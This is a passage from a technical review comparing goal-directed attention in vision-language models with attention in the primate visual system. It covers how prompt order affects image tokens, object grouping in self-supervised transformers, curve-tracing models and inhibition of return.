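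The model is then much like the translation decoder of Bahdanau and colleagues, which could mix the source vectors in different proportions but couldn't change them. A few models have no separate encoder. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one, Gemma 4 12B Unified, in which a linear map sends 280 image tokens straight into the language model. The same network then processes the image and the question, but if a causal mask applies between them, the question must come first to affect the image tokens.

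This may not matter for performance if the image tokens contain everything the answer requires, since reading them selectively could work as well as changing them. The limitation becomes serious when encoding has discarded the relevant detail. In the model that Thirukovalluru and colleagues started from, a square of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 1,024 patches, which the connector condenses into 256 tokens. If a small word on a scanned page is lost in this process, later attention weights can't recover it.

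### Putting the question first

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a question changes image tokens when the mask allows it to. Abhinandan and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the final states of the image tokens and those produced by the same image on its own. With the question after the image, the average cosine was 0.91. The question can't have caused this difference, and they attribute it to the system prompt, which came before the image. With the question before the image, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches.

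They also translated the states of individual patches into the words they most favored. When the question was whether an adult was chasing a child, patches that had favored "boy" and "running" favored "ahead" and "chase" instead. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the question steers perception. They may be right, but the patches might only have copied words from the question without extracting anything more from the picture. Driving feedback in the cortex raises the same problem. A stricter test would place the word "chase" before pictures with and without a chase, and check whether the patches distinguish the pictures better than they do without the word.

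Putting the question before the image made the answers worse. On NaturalBench, where a model scores only if it answers every question in a related group correctly, the main model got 27.0% of the groups right with the question first and 35.1% with the image first. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, found accuracy gaps of 6 to 26 percentage points in the same direction across three models and three other benchmarks. They also found that copying internal states from the image-first run into the question-first run had almost no effect in early layers but sharply improved accuracy in a narrow band of middle layers.

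To find out why, Abhinandan and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens by setting the attention scores to $-\infty$. They did this in every layer at the position where the model produces its answer.

| Link that they cut | Change in accuracy, question first | Change in accuracy, image first |
|---|---|---|
| From the question to the answer | +0.4 points | −5.6 points |
| From the image to the answer | −9.6 points | 0 |

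When the question comes first, hundreds of image tokens separate it from the answer, and the model seems to make little direct use of the question. When the image comes first, cutting the direct link from the image to the answer does no harm, presumably because the question's tokens already contain the image information needed for the answer.

Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, found something similar when two models had to choose between two descriptions of a video. Visual information entered mainly through the description tokens. To study how text influenced the processing of the video, they had to put the text first, because the usual order has no text-to-image links to cut.

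Abhinandan and colleagues then put the question both before and after the image, which raised the NaturalBench score to 35.0%, about the same as with a single image followed by the question. When they used the order image, question, image, question, the score rose to 37.4%. On Winoground, a harder test, this repeated order raised the score to 40.3%, from 31.8% with a single image followed by the question.

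This gives some support to the idea that a goal should influence how a model processes an image, but the second copy has another advantage. Each of its patches can draw on the whole first copy, whereas a patch in a single copy can draw only on the patches before it. A useful control would be to show the image twice before a single question, which would provide this wider view without the goal. The order of the prompt also affects the score. The order question, image, question, image has the same content but scored only 35.4%, which Abhinandan and colleagues attribute to the image-first format used in training.

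### Giving the encoder a goal, or letting the model look again

Developers can also feed the question into the image encoder. InstructBLIP, an earlier model, used the question only in the connector, but Thirukovalluru and colleagues let the image patches draw on it in every layer of the encoder. Average benchmark scores rose by 1.5 points in a small model and 1.3 points in a larger one, compared with models given the same additional training without the question. The small model's score on questions about scanned documents rose from 68.6 to 73.9, which fits the idea that a goal helps when the encoder can't keep every detail. But the models also did well when the encoder received a generic question instead of the real one, so part of the gain probably came from a better-trained encoder rather than from selection.

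Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, provide clearer evidence of a goal signal. They left the weights of the vision transformer DINOv2 unchanged and added cross-attention to every other layer. Here the image patches supply the queries and the text supplies the keys and values, so information flows from the text into the image tokens:

$$Z^{(\ell+1)}=Z^{(\ell)}+\tanh(\alpha_\ell)\,\hat Z^{(\ell)}$$

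$Z^{(\ell)}$ stands for the patch tokens at layer $\ell$, $\hat Z^{(\ell)}$ for the information they receive from the text, and $\alpha_\ell$ for a learned number that controls the signal's strength. Setting every $\alpha_\ell$ to zero completely removes the goal's influence and restores the original model. This is a much cleaner intervention than silencing some of the fibers from a monkey's frontal eye field.

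The test used photographs of six kinds of scene with small objects edited into them. Given a kitchen with a fruit bowl, for example, the model had to find another kitchen with a fruit bowl. DINOv2 succeeded 44% of the time, and the new model succeeded 96% of the time when prompted with the object's name. Prompting it with a random wrong object name lowered its success rate by 48.3 points, almost to DINOv2's level. This shows that the content of the prompt caused the improvement. The gain on a benchmark of unedited photographs was smaller, from 9.6% to 25.4%.

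*iGVLM* (2026) uses a method that looks more like feature-based gain. It adjusts every encoder layer with adaptive layer normalization, which usually multiplies each channel by a factor and adds an offset, both computed from the instruction. The factor is the same at every position, so it can strengthen a feature across the whole image, but the offset acts more like driving feedback.

In these encoders, the signal comes from the text and doesn't depend on what the model has found in the image. The frontal cortex, by contrast, can change its signals as the animal sees more. *Query-adaptive Recurrent Tokenization* (2026) combines a goal with recurrence by using the question to determine what to encode and how many tokens to use.

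Some current models can call a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. The model specifies the region in its text output, and the encoder processes that region as a new image. The new tokens come after the question and the model's reasoning, so the causal mask allows both to influence them. Even if the encoder never receives the question, it processes pixels that the model selected based on the question.

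The closest biological equivalent to a crop tool is an eye movement. *Foveation* (Pramod and Deza, 2026), a review of why animals see sharply in only a small part of the visual field, describes gaze as part of a closed loop in which people look where more detail should improve their current decision. The monkeys in the V4 and MT experiments kept their eyes still, so a crop tool doesn't reproduce the gain those experiments measured. It could still make up for much of what a model loses when it lacks an internal signal.

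Goal signals and loops can therefore occur separately, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Can the goal affect the image tokens? | Can the model's own later output affect how it processes the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer that repeats one block | No, it has no goal | Yes |
| Image before question, with a causal mask | No | No |
| Question before image, with a causal mask | Yes, in the language model | No |
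| Text added inside the image encoder | Yes, in the encoder | No |
| Model that chooses a crop and encodes it | Yes, for the new tokens | Yes, through the new image |

### Does a model's attention follow the task as human gaze does?

A decoder can weight the same image tokens differently for different tasks. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian and colleagues compared these weights with human eye movements. They recorded the gaze of 49 people on 200 photographs. For 22 people, the task was to describe the scene. The other 27 did what the study calls the social task, which was to say what a person in the photograph was paying attention to.

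They also trained four models to write captions for the two tasks. Each model paired one of two encoders, a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT), with one of two decoders, a transformer or an LSTM (a type of recurrent network). The LSTM decoders used the attention method of Bahdanau and colleagues, and the transformer decoders used cross-attention.

For each image, Christian and colleagues measured how well the ranking of locations by attention weight matched the ranking by human gaze. They expressed this as a percentage of the average match between two people, which served as a human ceiling. They also measured the similarity between each model's maps of the same image in the two tasks, with 1 meaning identical rankings.

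| Encoder and decoder | Match with gaze, description | Match with gaze, social task | Similarity between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89.0% | 88.8% | 0.75 |
| ViT and LSTM | 82.5% | 81.3% | 0.77 |
| CNN and transformer | 60.3% | 73.8% | 0.34 |
| ViT and transformer | 46.8% | 56.6% | 0.35 |
| People | 100% (ceiling) | 100% (ceiling) | 0.66 |

The LSTM decoders matched human gaze better than the transformers did, but the LSTMs' attention changed less between tasks than people's gaze did, while the transformers' attention changed more. The choice of decoder accounted for 43% of the variance in the match with gaze, and the choice of encoder for 9%.

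The high LSTM scores overstate how closely the models' attention matches human gaze. The models spread their attention almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 image locations, while human gaze was concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The scoring method uses only the ranking of locations, so an almost flat map can score high if its tiny differences are in the right order. A map of people's tendency to look at the center scored 94% on the description task, and one that marked every person in the photograph scored 98% on the social task. Both beat all four models. When Christian and colleagues removed the effect of this center bias, the LSTM models scored between 54% and 68% and the transformers between 36% and 54%.

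The results also don't show that transformers in general match human gaze poorly. The transformer decoders were larger and deeper than the LSTMs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decoder type. Molmo 7B-D, a much larger pretrained model whose language model is a transformer, scored 86% on the social task and 94% on the description task. It kept more of its score than any of the four trained models when the center effect was removed from the comparison.

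The change between tasks is weak evidence of a goal signal because Christian and colleagues compared two versions of each model rather than one model under two instructions. They trained each model to describe scenes and then trained it further on social captions, using the earlier weights for one task and the later weights for the other. A monkey's brain can switch between goals within seconds without retraining. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that the changes in their encoders happen during training and stay fixed when the model runs. To test for a goal signal, they would have to train one model on both tasks and change only the instruction.

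They also tested how well the attention maps predicted brain activity in eight other people who had viewed photographs in a scanner. They expected the best predictions in the parietal cortex, which helps assign priority to locations, but the predictions there were the worst. The encoder affected the predictions, but the decoder made no overall difference. The maps may have predicted parietal activity poorly because they showed where people look when they describe a scene, while the people in the scanner had kept their eyes on the center and done a memory task.

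### Visual errors that more reasoning doesn't fix

If a model encodes the image without the question, more reasoning should help less with visual details than with text. A model can rework a sum in writing repeatedly, but in an image question it keeps returning to the same image tokens. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reports a pattern of this kind. The study gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four similar questions, and ran each question six times.

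The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. On this measure, the five models scored 80.5% to 92.4%. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers across the 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

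More reasoning helped much less with images. Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort lowered its consistency score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. The models had no tools, so they couldn't crop the image. People, who could look back at the picture, found the visual questions among the easiest.

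The 73% figure is less striking given how the test was designed. About 58% of the questions came with an image, so visual errors would have been common anyway. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had failed. An AI judge assigned the causes of the errors, though a second AI judge agreed with it in 84% of cases and found almost the same share of perception errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses on a separate set of 2,876 visual questions designed to be easy for people.

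A missing goal signal would explain why reasoning helps so little, but other explanations fit just as well. The encoder might lose fine detail regardless of the question, or training might include too few examples of counting and tracing paths. The image tokens might also contain the detail but the language model fails to use it. In that case, the remedy would be to improve how the language model uses the tokens rather than to send the encoder a goal signal.

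The differences between models are also evidence against a fixed limit. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached a consistency score of 90.2% on vision tasks, while several other models scored below 50%. The scores alone don't show whether Astra encodes images without the question. If it does, a model can overcome most of these errors without a goal signal. If it doesn't, its success might suggest that models need one.

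An experiment on models with known designs could test whether the lack of a goal signal causes perception errors. One condition would place the real question both before and after each image. The other would place an irrelevant question of the same length before the image and the real question after it. The model could read the real question just before answering in both conditions, but the question could influence the image tokens only in the first. Fewer perception errors in the first condition would be evidence that the missing signal causes some of them. Similarly, comparing crops chosen by the model with random crops of the same size would separate the benefit of selecting the right region from the benefit of having more pixels.

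## Testing whether attention selects whole objects

A viewer's goal can direct attention to a place or a feature, but neither is enough to pick out an object reliably. A cat behind a chair appears in the same part of the image as the chair legs, and its gray fur may match the carpet. If attention selects whole objects, attending to one part of an object should also improve the processing of its other parts.

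### Evidence that people select whole objects

Duncan (1984), in *Selective attention and the organization of visual information*, briefly showed people a small box with a line struck through it. The box was tall or short and had a gap on one side, while the line was dotted or dashed and leaned left or right. In four experiments with 108 people, participants could make two judgments about the same object at once with no loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell when one judgment was about the box and the other about the line. The display was less than a degree across, so attention to a place would have covered both objects. Duncan and Nimmo-Smith (1996), in *Objects and attributes in divided attention*, found the same drop in accuracy for judgments of color, brightness, texture, length, location and motion, with one exception.

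Another method is to draw attention to one end of an object and then test the other end. Egly, Driver and Rafal (1994), in *Shifting visual attention between objects and locations*, showed people two outline rectangles and cued one end of one of them. The target, a change in brightness, appeared at the cued end 75% of the time. When it appeared elsewhere, people responded faster if it was at the far end of the cued rectangle than at an equally distant place in the other rectangle.

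Attention may have spread through the cued rectangle, or people may have checked the rest of that rectangle first when they didn't find the target at the cue. *Object selection by automatic spreading of top-down attentional signals in V1* supports the first explanation. The researchers scanned the brains of 24 adults and reconstructed where attention had enhanced activity in V1. Attention to a cued spot enhanced the whole object at that spot, even when the object was irrelevant to the task and people had no reason to search it. But these scans measure blood flow over seconds, so they can't show whether the enhancement spread gradually.

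### Selecting one of two overlapping objects

O'Craven, Downing and Kanwisher (1999), in *fMRI evidence for objects as the units of attentional selection*, showed people a transparent face over a house, with one of the two moving. Different regions of the brain respond most to faces, houses and motion, so a scan can measure how strongly the brain is processing each. When people attended to the motion, activity also rose in the region for the moving object, even though they didn't need to know what it was. Spatial attention can't explain this because the face and the house were in the same place, and attention to motion as a feature doesn't explain why the brain would process a moving face more fully.

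In 2014 Baldauf and Desimone looked for the source of this kind of selection by showing people overlapping streams of faces and houses. Activity in the inferior frontal junction, a region of the frontal cortex, synchronized with the face region when people attended to faces and with the house region when they attended to houses. The frontal activity came slightly earlier in each cycle, as expected if the junction were the source. This makes the junction a candidate for sending signals about which object matters, but Baldauf and Desimone did not silence it, so the evidence is weaker than the evidence that the frontal eye field controls spatial attention.

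Recordings from single neurons suggest how the visual cortex keeps overlapping objects apart. Many neurons in V2 respond more strongly to an edge when the object it belongs to is on a particular side of the edge. *Figure–ground organization and the emergence of proto-objects in the visual cortex* (von der Heydt, 2015) reviews experiments in which the border between two overlapping squares lay in such a neuron's receptive field. A neuron that preferred objects on the left usually fired more when the monkey attended to the left square than to the right one, whichever square was in front. The neurons' responses depended on the object's side even when the monkey was not attending to the object. Some grouping therefore seems to happen without attention, and attention can then select one of the groups.

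To explain this, von der Heydt proposes "grouping cells" in a higher visual area. Each one adds up signals from edges around a possible object and sends feedback to the neurons that supplied them. A top-down signal would need to activate only the grouping cell, whose feedback would then enhance responses along the object's whole outline. The neurons' preference for one side appears as early as 10 to 35 milliseconds after their first response, while signals spreading sideways through V1 or V2 would take about 100 milliseconds. This timing favors feedback from a higher area, which travels along faster fibers. Grouping cells are still hypothetical, but experiments have confirmed the model's prediction that two edge neurons sharing a grouping cell fire more synchronously when the same object activates both.

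### Tracing a curve

Curve tracing adds to the experiments with overlapping objects by showing how attention's selection develops over time. In this task, which van Kerkoerle and colleagues also used, a person or monkey must mentally follow a curve from the point they are looking at to its other end. According to Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema (2026), in *How the visual brain can learn to parse images*, Jolicoeur and colleagues found that people's reaction time was proportional to the curve's length.

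*Object-based attention in the primary visual cortex of the macaque monkey* (Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse, 1998) reported that V1 responses to the target curve are enhanced after a delay. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues later studied this enhancement layer by layer. Other recordings showed that the enhancement starts later in neurons whose receptive fields are farther along the curve, so it seems to travel along the curve from the point where the monkey is looking.

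There is limited but direct evidence that the human cortex does the same. In *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity*, Self, Peters and colleagues (2016) recorded from two electrodes in V2 or V3 of a patient being tested for epilepsy. Responses to the target and distractor curves were similar during the first 150 milliseconds, but responses to the target curve were stronger between 200 and 500 milliseconds. The result comes from one person and 135 correct trials, too few to measure how the delay changed along the curve.

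The enhancement also spreads more slowly near a distractor. In an experiment that Mollard and colleagues describe, Pooresmaeili and colleagues created a bottleneck where a distractor came close to the target curve. When they narrowed the gap, the enhancement came later in V1 neurons with receptive fields beyond the bottleneck, but its timing didn't change in neurons with receptive fields before the bottleneck. A general loss of visibility or alertness would not have delayed the enhancement only on the far part of the curve.

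### The growth-cone account

The growth-cone account attributes this delay to receptive field size. Where the curves are far apart, the enhancement can spread between neurons in higher areas, whose large receptive fields cover a long stretch of the curve in each step. Where a distractor is near, a large receptive field would include both curves, so the enhancement must spread in shorter steps between V1 neurons, which have small receptive fields. A growth cone is the area covered by one step.

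Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema (2016), in *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans*, extended this account from curves to shapes. For each point inside an object, they found the diameter $d$ of the largest circle centered there that fits within the object's boundaries. The predicted reaction time is, in effect,

$$RT=RT_0+C\,\min_{\text{paths}}\int \frac{ds}{d(s)}$$

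where $s$ is the distance along a path from one dot to the other, $RT_0$ is the time for everything other than spreading, and $C$ is the time per growth cone. The integral counts the growth cones along the path. A path of 8 degrees takes two of them through a region 4 degrees wide and eight through a region 1 degree wide. At 24 milliseconds each, that is 48 milliseconds or 192. If the viewer moves closer, the path and the width grow by the same proportion and the prediction stays the same. This matches the finding that viewing distance has little effect on the time people need to trace a curve.

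Jeurissen and colleagues tested the formula by asking people whether two dots were on the same object. For line drawings scrambled to make the objects hard to recognize, the formula explained 58% of the variance in reaction times. A rival model, in which attention spreads at the same speed everywhere, explained about 13%. Each growth cone took an estimated 24 milliseconds. At the typical spacing of neurons with neighboring receptive fields, this corresponds to a speed of 8 to 16 centimeters per second, within the range that researchers have measured for horizontal spread in the visual cortex.

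They also repeated the rectangle experiment with broad and narrow bars and varied the time between the cue and the target. The advantage for targets in the cued bar peaked after 344 milliseconds with broad bars and 463 milliseconds with narrow ones. These times gave a similar estimate of 31 milliseconds per growth cone. The bar's width should matter if attention spreads through the object, but there is no obvious reason for it to matter if people only choose which object to search first.

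The formula works much less well for detailed cartoons and color photographs, where it did no better than the rival models. It uses only the outline, so it can't account for the possibility that stripes might slow the spread or that recognizing a lemur might help the viewer connect the animal to its tail. The slow spread is compatible with the fast assignment of edges that von der Heydt describes, because the visual system may group nearby edges quickly and need more time to determine whether distant parts belong together.

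### A model that learns to trace

Mollard and colleagues built a neural network that learns to spread an enhancement at several scales. A feedforward part of the network determines where spreading is safe, using units with receptive fields 1, 3, 9 and 27 pixels wide. In the curve task, a unit becomes active only if the pixels in its receptive field are connected and in line. If two curves fall in the same large receptive field, its unit stays inactive and the network has to spread the enhancement at a finer scale.

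The other part spreads the enhancement through horizontal and feedback connections, with a loop of cell types from the mouse visual cortex. The connections activate VIP cells, which inhibit SOM cells, which in turn inhibit the excitatory pyramidal cells. Inhibiting an inhibitor in this way is called disinhibition. For one location, leaving out the connection weights, the equations are

$$v=\text{clip}(h+f),\qquad s=\max(0,\,1-v),\qquad y=\max\big(0,\;g\,(u-s)\big)$$

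Here $h$ and $f$ are the horizontal and feedback inputs, and $v$ and $s$ are the activities of the VIP and SOM cells. The forward input is $u$, and $y$ is the activity of the pyramidal cell. The clip function keeps $v$ within limits. The gate $g$ is close to 1 where the first part of the network allows spreading and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose the forward input is 0.8 at a point on the target curve. At first $v$ is 0 and $s$ is 1, so the pyramidal cell is silent. When an active neighbor raises $v$ to 1, $s$ falls to 0 and $y$ rises to 0.8, which allows this cell to release the next one. The enhancement therefore moves along the curve without fading, as it did in the researchers' earlier model. It also can't grow out of control, because $y$ never exceeds the forward input. Without forward input there is no activity, so the feedback is modulatory.

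The networks learned by trial and error and were rewarded whenever they chose the end of the correct curve. Five networks trained on curves of up to 7 pixels traced 15 new curves of 30 pixels without error. Narrowing a gap delayed the enhancement only beyond the gap, as in the monkeys. After brief retraining on shapes, the networks explained 55% of the variance in people's reaction times to the scrambled drawings. The growth-cone formula explained 63%, and no model could explain more than about 67%, because people's responses were inconsistent.

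These results show that the mechanism can work and can be learned, but Mollard and colleagues gave the network a good deal of help. They trained the forward part separately, with the correct answers for each scale, and training both parts together did not reliably produce grouping at every scale. They also replaced photographs with filled-in outlines, so the network didn't have to work out which patches belonged to the same object. The tracing starts from a red pixel in the image, so the network models how selection spreads but not how a goal from the frontal cortex would start it.

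### A model that receives a goal from above

The model of Papale and colleagues does start from a goal. Its forward pathway runs through layers named after V1, V2, V4, IT and the frontal cortex and recognizes 12 kinds of object: the ten digits, squares and rectangles. At the top, an attention signal specifies one kind, such as "square", and a feedback pathway carries it back down to the V1 layer. At each of the three lower levels, the model computes

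$$b_i=\max\big(0,\;a_i\,(z_{i+1}+\beta_i)\big),\qquad c_i=b_i-a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the forward response at level $i$, $z_{i+1}$ is the feedback from the level above, $\beta_i$ is a learned constant and $b_i$ is the modulated response. The difference $c_i$ is what the model passes down to the next level.

For example, suppose a unit has a forward response of 2 and $\beta$ is 1. Feedback of 0.5 raises the response to 3 and sends a signal of 1 downward. Feedback of −0.5 lowers the response to 1 and sends −1. If the forward response is 0, the response and the downward signal are both 0 whatever the feedback. Subtracting the forward response leaves mainly the information about what to select.

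With this feedback, the V1 layer marked the pixels of the chosen object precisely, even when digits overlapped a textured square. It mislabeled fewer than 0.1% of background pixels. Its activity also followed a similar order to that in monkey V1. The layer first responded to the stimulus, then responded more strongly to figures than to the background, and finally showed an effect of attention. This effect was larger than in monkeys, probably because the researchers had trained the model to give every pixel of the chosen object an activity of 1.

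Papale and colleagues simulated only one pass up and one pass down, so the selected outline can't return to the higher layers and improve recognition, which could then improve the outline. The model also selects a *kind* of object. If the image contained two squares, the attention signal couldn't specify one of them. The model therefore couldn't trace one of two similar curves, a task that Mollard's network performs. A fuller model would need both a top-down goal and repeated spreading from a particular place.

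Neither model shows that selecting whole objects requires feedback. Papale and colleagues based theirs on an earlier network that did the same kind of task entirely in the forward direction, using extra layers to turn an object category back into pixels. They also point out that transformers without recurrence can segment images accurately. One of these, Segment Anything, outlines the object at the point where a user clicks on a photograph, much as a monkey selects the object indicated by a cue.

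The evidence that brains use feedback for this purpose comes from animal experiments. Papale and colleagues cite work by Kirchberger and colleagues, who silenced higher visual areas in mice. The first response in V1 survived, but the later enhancement of figures dropped sharply. When they silenced V1 only after its first response, the mice could still detect simple stimuli but had trouble telling figures from the background. The late activity in V1 therefore matters for perceiving figures, at least in mice.

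### The two-dot test on transformers

A vision transformer has no obvious equivalent of reaction time, because every image passes through the same number of layers. In *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans* (2023), Adeli, Ahn and colleagues addressed this by adding a process that takes a variable number of steps. They first asked 42 people whether two dots on a photograph were on the same object. Each person did 256 of the 1,024 trials. One dot was in the center and the other was 3 or 6 degrees away. People responded faster when the dots were on the same object, and fastest when they were also close together.

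The researchers then took the keys from the last layer of DINO, the self-supervised vision transformer, and computed the dot product of every pair. Patches on the same object tended to have similar keys. They used these similarities in an algorithm of their own:

1. Start with the patch under the central dot.
2. Calculate how similar each other patch is, on average, to all the patches selected so far.
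3. Add the patches that are above a threshold and connected to the selected region.
4. Lower the threshold and repeat, for up to 20 steps.

The predicted reaction time is the number of steps until the region reaches the second dot. Suppose the region contains two patches, and a neighboring patch has a similarity of 0.9 to one and 0.5 to the other. Its average similarity is 0.7, so the patch stays out while the threshold is 0.8 and joins when the threshold falls to 0.6.

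The experiment shows that the transformer's features can guide a spreading process, but not that the transformer contains one. DINO itself doesn't select a starting patch, lower a threshold or expand a region. It also doesn't compute the similarities between keys that guide the spread, since self-attention compares queries with keys. The added rules account for part of the result. The region must stay connected, so it has to cover the patches in between before it can reach a distant dot, and this builds in some effect of distance.

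*Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer study that tested individual trials; 72 people did 1,020 of them. Times predicted from the features of self-supervised transformers had a correlation of up to 0.25 with people's average times, compared with 0.10 and 0.12 for two convolutional networks. The transformers' advantage is real, but even their best result explains only about 6% of the variance. The algorithm also wrongly predicted that distance would matter when the dots were on *different* objects, probably because the threshold keeps falling until the region spreads past the object's edge.

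The latest version of the test leaves out the spreading. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used about 30,000 labeled examples to train a small network to judge whether the two dots were on the same object, given the final states of the patches under them. They then tested it on the 1,020 trials, where guessing would give 50% and people scored 90%.

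| Model | Type | Training | Large dataset? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Transformer | Self-supervised | Yes | 91.9% |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | Self-supervised | Yes | 89.0% |
| DINOv3 ConvNext | Convolutional | Copied from a DINOv3 transformer | Yes | 86.7% |
| MAE | Transformer | Self-supervised | No | 80.7% |
| DINO | Transformer | Self-supervised | No | 76.5% |
| ViT | Transformer | Labels | Yes | 72.2% |
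| ViT | Transformer | Labels | No | 70.6% |
| ConvNext | Convolutional | Labels | Yes | 67.4% |
| ConvNext | Convolutional | Labels | No | 60.0% |

A single forward pass can therefore give each patch enough information about its object to match people's accuracy on this task. Self-attention helps but is apparently not essential, since a convolutional network trained to imitate DINOv3 did far better than the transformers trained on labels. The benefit of training without labels is somewhat smaller than it looks in the table. Among the transformers trained without a large dataset, DINO leads the label-trained model by only 6 percentage points, so much of DINOv3's lead could come from more data and other improvements.

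Adeli and colleagues also trained the four label-trained models further to match the similarities between their patches to those in DINOv3. Accuracy rose by about 8 to 18 points. This is stronger evidence that patch similarity matters than comparing separate models would be, although it isn't surprising that copying the best model's structure helps.

High accuracy in this test shows that a model groups patches by object, but not that it selects an object. DINOv3 makes the patches within a dog similar to one another, and likewise those within the sofa behind it, without favoring either object. The closest biological parallel is the assignment of edges to objects in V2, which occurs without attention. To show object-based attention, a model would also have to respond more strongly to one of the objects when the goal changes. Ruthardt and colleagues' text-guided version of DINOv2 would be a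 good candidate. An experimenter could prompt it with "dog" or "sofa" for the same photograph and measure whether the change in its response covers all of the named object and stops where the two overlap.

Comparing layers might also show whether the transformer groups patches gradually. In DINOv3, the similarities between patches match the objects better in deeper layers. If nearby pairs of patches on the same object became similar in earlier layers than distant pairs did, the layers would be acting somewhat like the time steps in curve tracing. But the architecture gives no reason to expect this, because any patch can draw on any other in the first layer.

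### Binding features to the right object

Grouping patches is part of a larger task that psychologists call binding. A picture of a red square and a green circle has the same colors and shapes as a picture of a green square and a red circle. To tell them apart, a system has to represent which color goes with which shape.

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), Li, Salehi and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that reads information from a model's internal states, to tell whether two image patches belonged to the same object. It was over 90% accurate for self-supervised transformers and markedly less accurate for those trained on labels. When the researchers removed this information, the models did worse on other tasks. This suggests that the models use the information, which the probe's accuracy alone can't show.

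Vision-language models can still assign features to the wrong object. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues tested leading models of 2024. The models could find an object with a unique color no matter how many other objects were present. When only a combination of features identified the target, such as a red circle among red squares and green circles, accuracy fell as the scene became more crowded. The models also made more mistakes describing scenes in which several objects shared features, where it is easier to swap one object's color or shape with another's.

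Campbell and colleagues compare these errors with those that people make when they have too little time to attend to each object in turn. The comparison supports the idea that a single sweep works poorly for crowded scenes and that selecting objects one at a time helps. The number of objects doesn't fully explain the errors, because the models could handle crowded scenes when one feature was enough.

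Newer models are much better, but they still make mistakes of this general kind. Miscounting objects was among the most common errors in the test by Kelly and colleagues. Some of these miscounts could be binding errors, in which the model merges two similar objects or counts one twice. Others could occur because the encoder lost small objects. An experiment could separate these causes by varying how many features the objects share while keeping their number, size and spacing the same. Binding errors should increase with the number of shared features, while errors from lost detail should stay about the same.

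## Testing whether a system avoids what it has already examined

If attention always went to the most conspicuous object, it would stay there. A viewer who selects objects one at a time therefore needs a way to move on. Inhibition of return, in which people are slower or less likely to select a place or an object again for a short time after attending to it, may help.

### The cueing experiment

Posner and Cohen reported the effect in 1984. Hautekiet, Langerock and Vergauwe (2024) describe the procedure in *Putting the “Return” Back in the Inhibition of Return Effect*. Participants kept their eyes on the middle of three boxes in a row. One of the outer boxes brightened for 150 milliseconds, which drew attention to it. A probe then appeared in one of the boxes, up to half a second after the cue, and participants pressed a key as soon as they noticed it. The probe appeared in the middle box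 on 60% of trials, which gave participants a reason to return their attention there.

When the probe came within 150 milliseconds of the cue, people responded faster if it was in the brightened box than if it was in the opposite one. When it came after 300 milliseconds or more, they responded more slowly if it was in the brightened box. *Saccadic Momentum and Facilitation of Return Saccades* puts the switch from faster to slower responses at about 225 milliseconds. *What Neuroscientific Studies Tell Us about Inhibition of Return* (Satel, Wilson and Klein, 2019) reports that the slowing can last for three seconds or more.

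Goal-driven attention doesn't seem to cause the effect. Posner and Cohen found no later slowing of responses at a place where people had voluntarily directed their attention. Satel and colleagues consider activity in the eye-movement system the most likely cause, though they say researchers still disagree about the nature of the effect.

A simpler explanation for part of the early slowing is adaptation, in which neurons respond less to a second stimulus in the same place. Satel and colleagues estimate that adaptation can slow responses for up to about 600 milliseconds. A weaker response to a repeated input therefore doesn't by itself show that a system has kept track of what it examined. For example, *Neuronal Population Activity in Macaque Visual Cortices Dynamically Changes through Repeated Fixations* reports that firing in V1, V2 and IT fell as monkeys looked at the same object again,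 but adaptation might explain the drop.

### Places, objects and the brain areas involved

If people move their eyes between the cue and the probe, the inhibition is stronger at the cued place in the scene than at the cued place on the retina. If the cued object moves, the inhibition can move with it, and sometimes it also remains at the old location. Removing the scene eliminates the inhibition. Satel and colleagues conclude that the brain attaches the inhibition to a representation of the scene or its objects.

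The superior colliculus, the midbrain structure whose inactivation impaired monkeys' attention without reducing cortical gain, is critical for generating the effect. People with damage to it provide the most direct evidence. The effect also occurs in babies less than four days old and in archer fish, which have very little cortex. (The fish spat more slowly at targets in a cued location.)

But the inhibition probably acts on the inputs to the colliculus rather than on the colliculus itself. Neurons there responded less to a target in a recently cued place, yet when experimenters stimulated the same neurons with a current, the monkeys' eyes moved sooner than usual, so the neurons themselves were evidently not inhibited.

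The cortex seems to record which locations have been examined in scene coordinates. After an eye movement, healthy people showed inhibition of return at both the retinal and the real-world location of the cue, while patients with damage to the right parietal cortex showed it only at the retinal location. In monkeys searching a display, parietal neurons responded less to distractors they had already looked at. Nikolaev, Meghanathan and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Refixation behavior in naturalistic viewing*, describe a possible source of this reduction in the frontal eye field, where 38 of 231 recorded neurons kept track of items the monkey had already fixated. Magnetic pulses over the right frontal eye field disrupt inhibition of return in people, which suggests that the area contributes to it.

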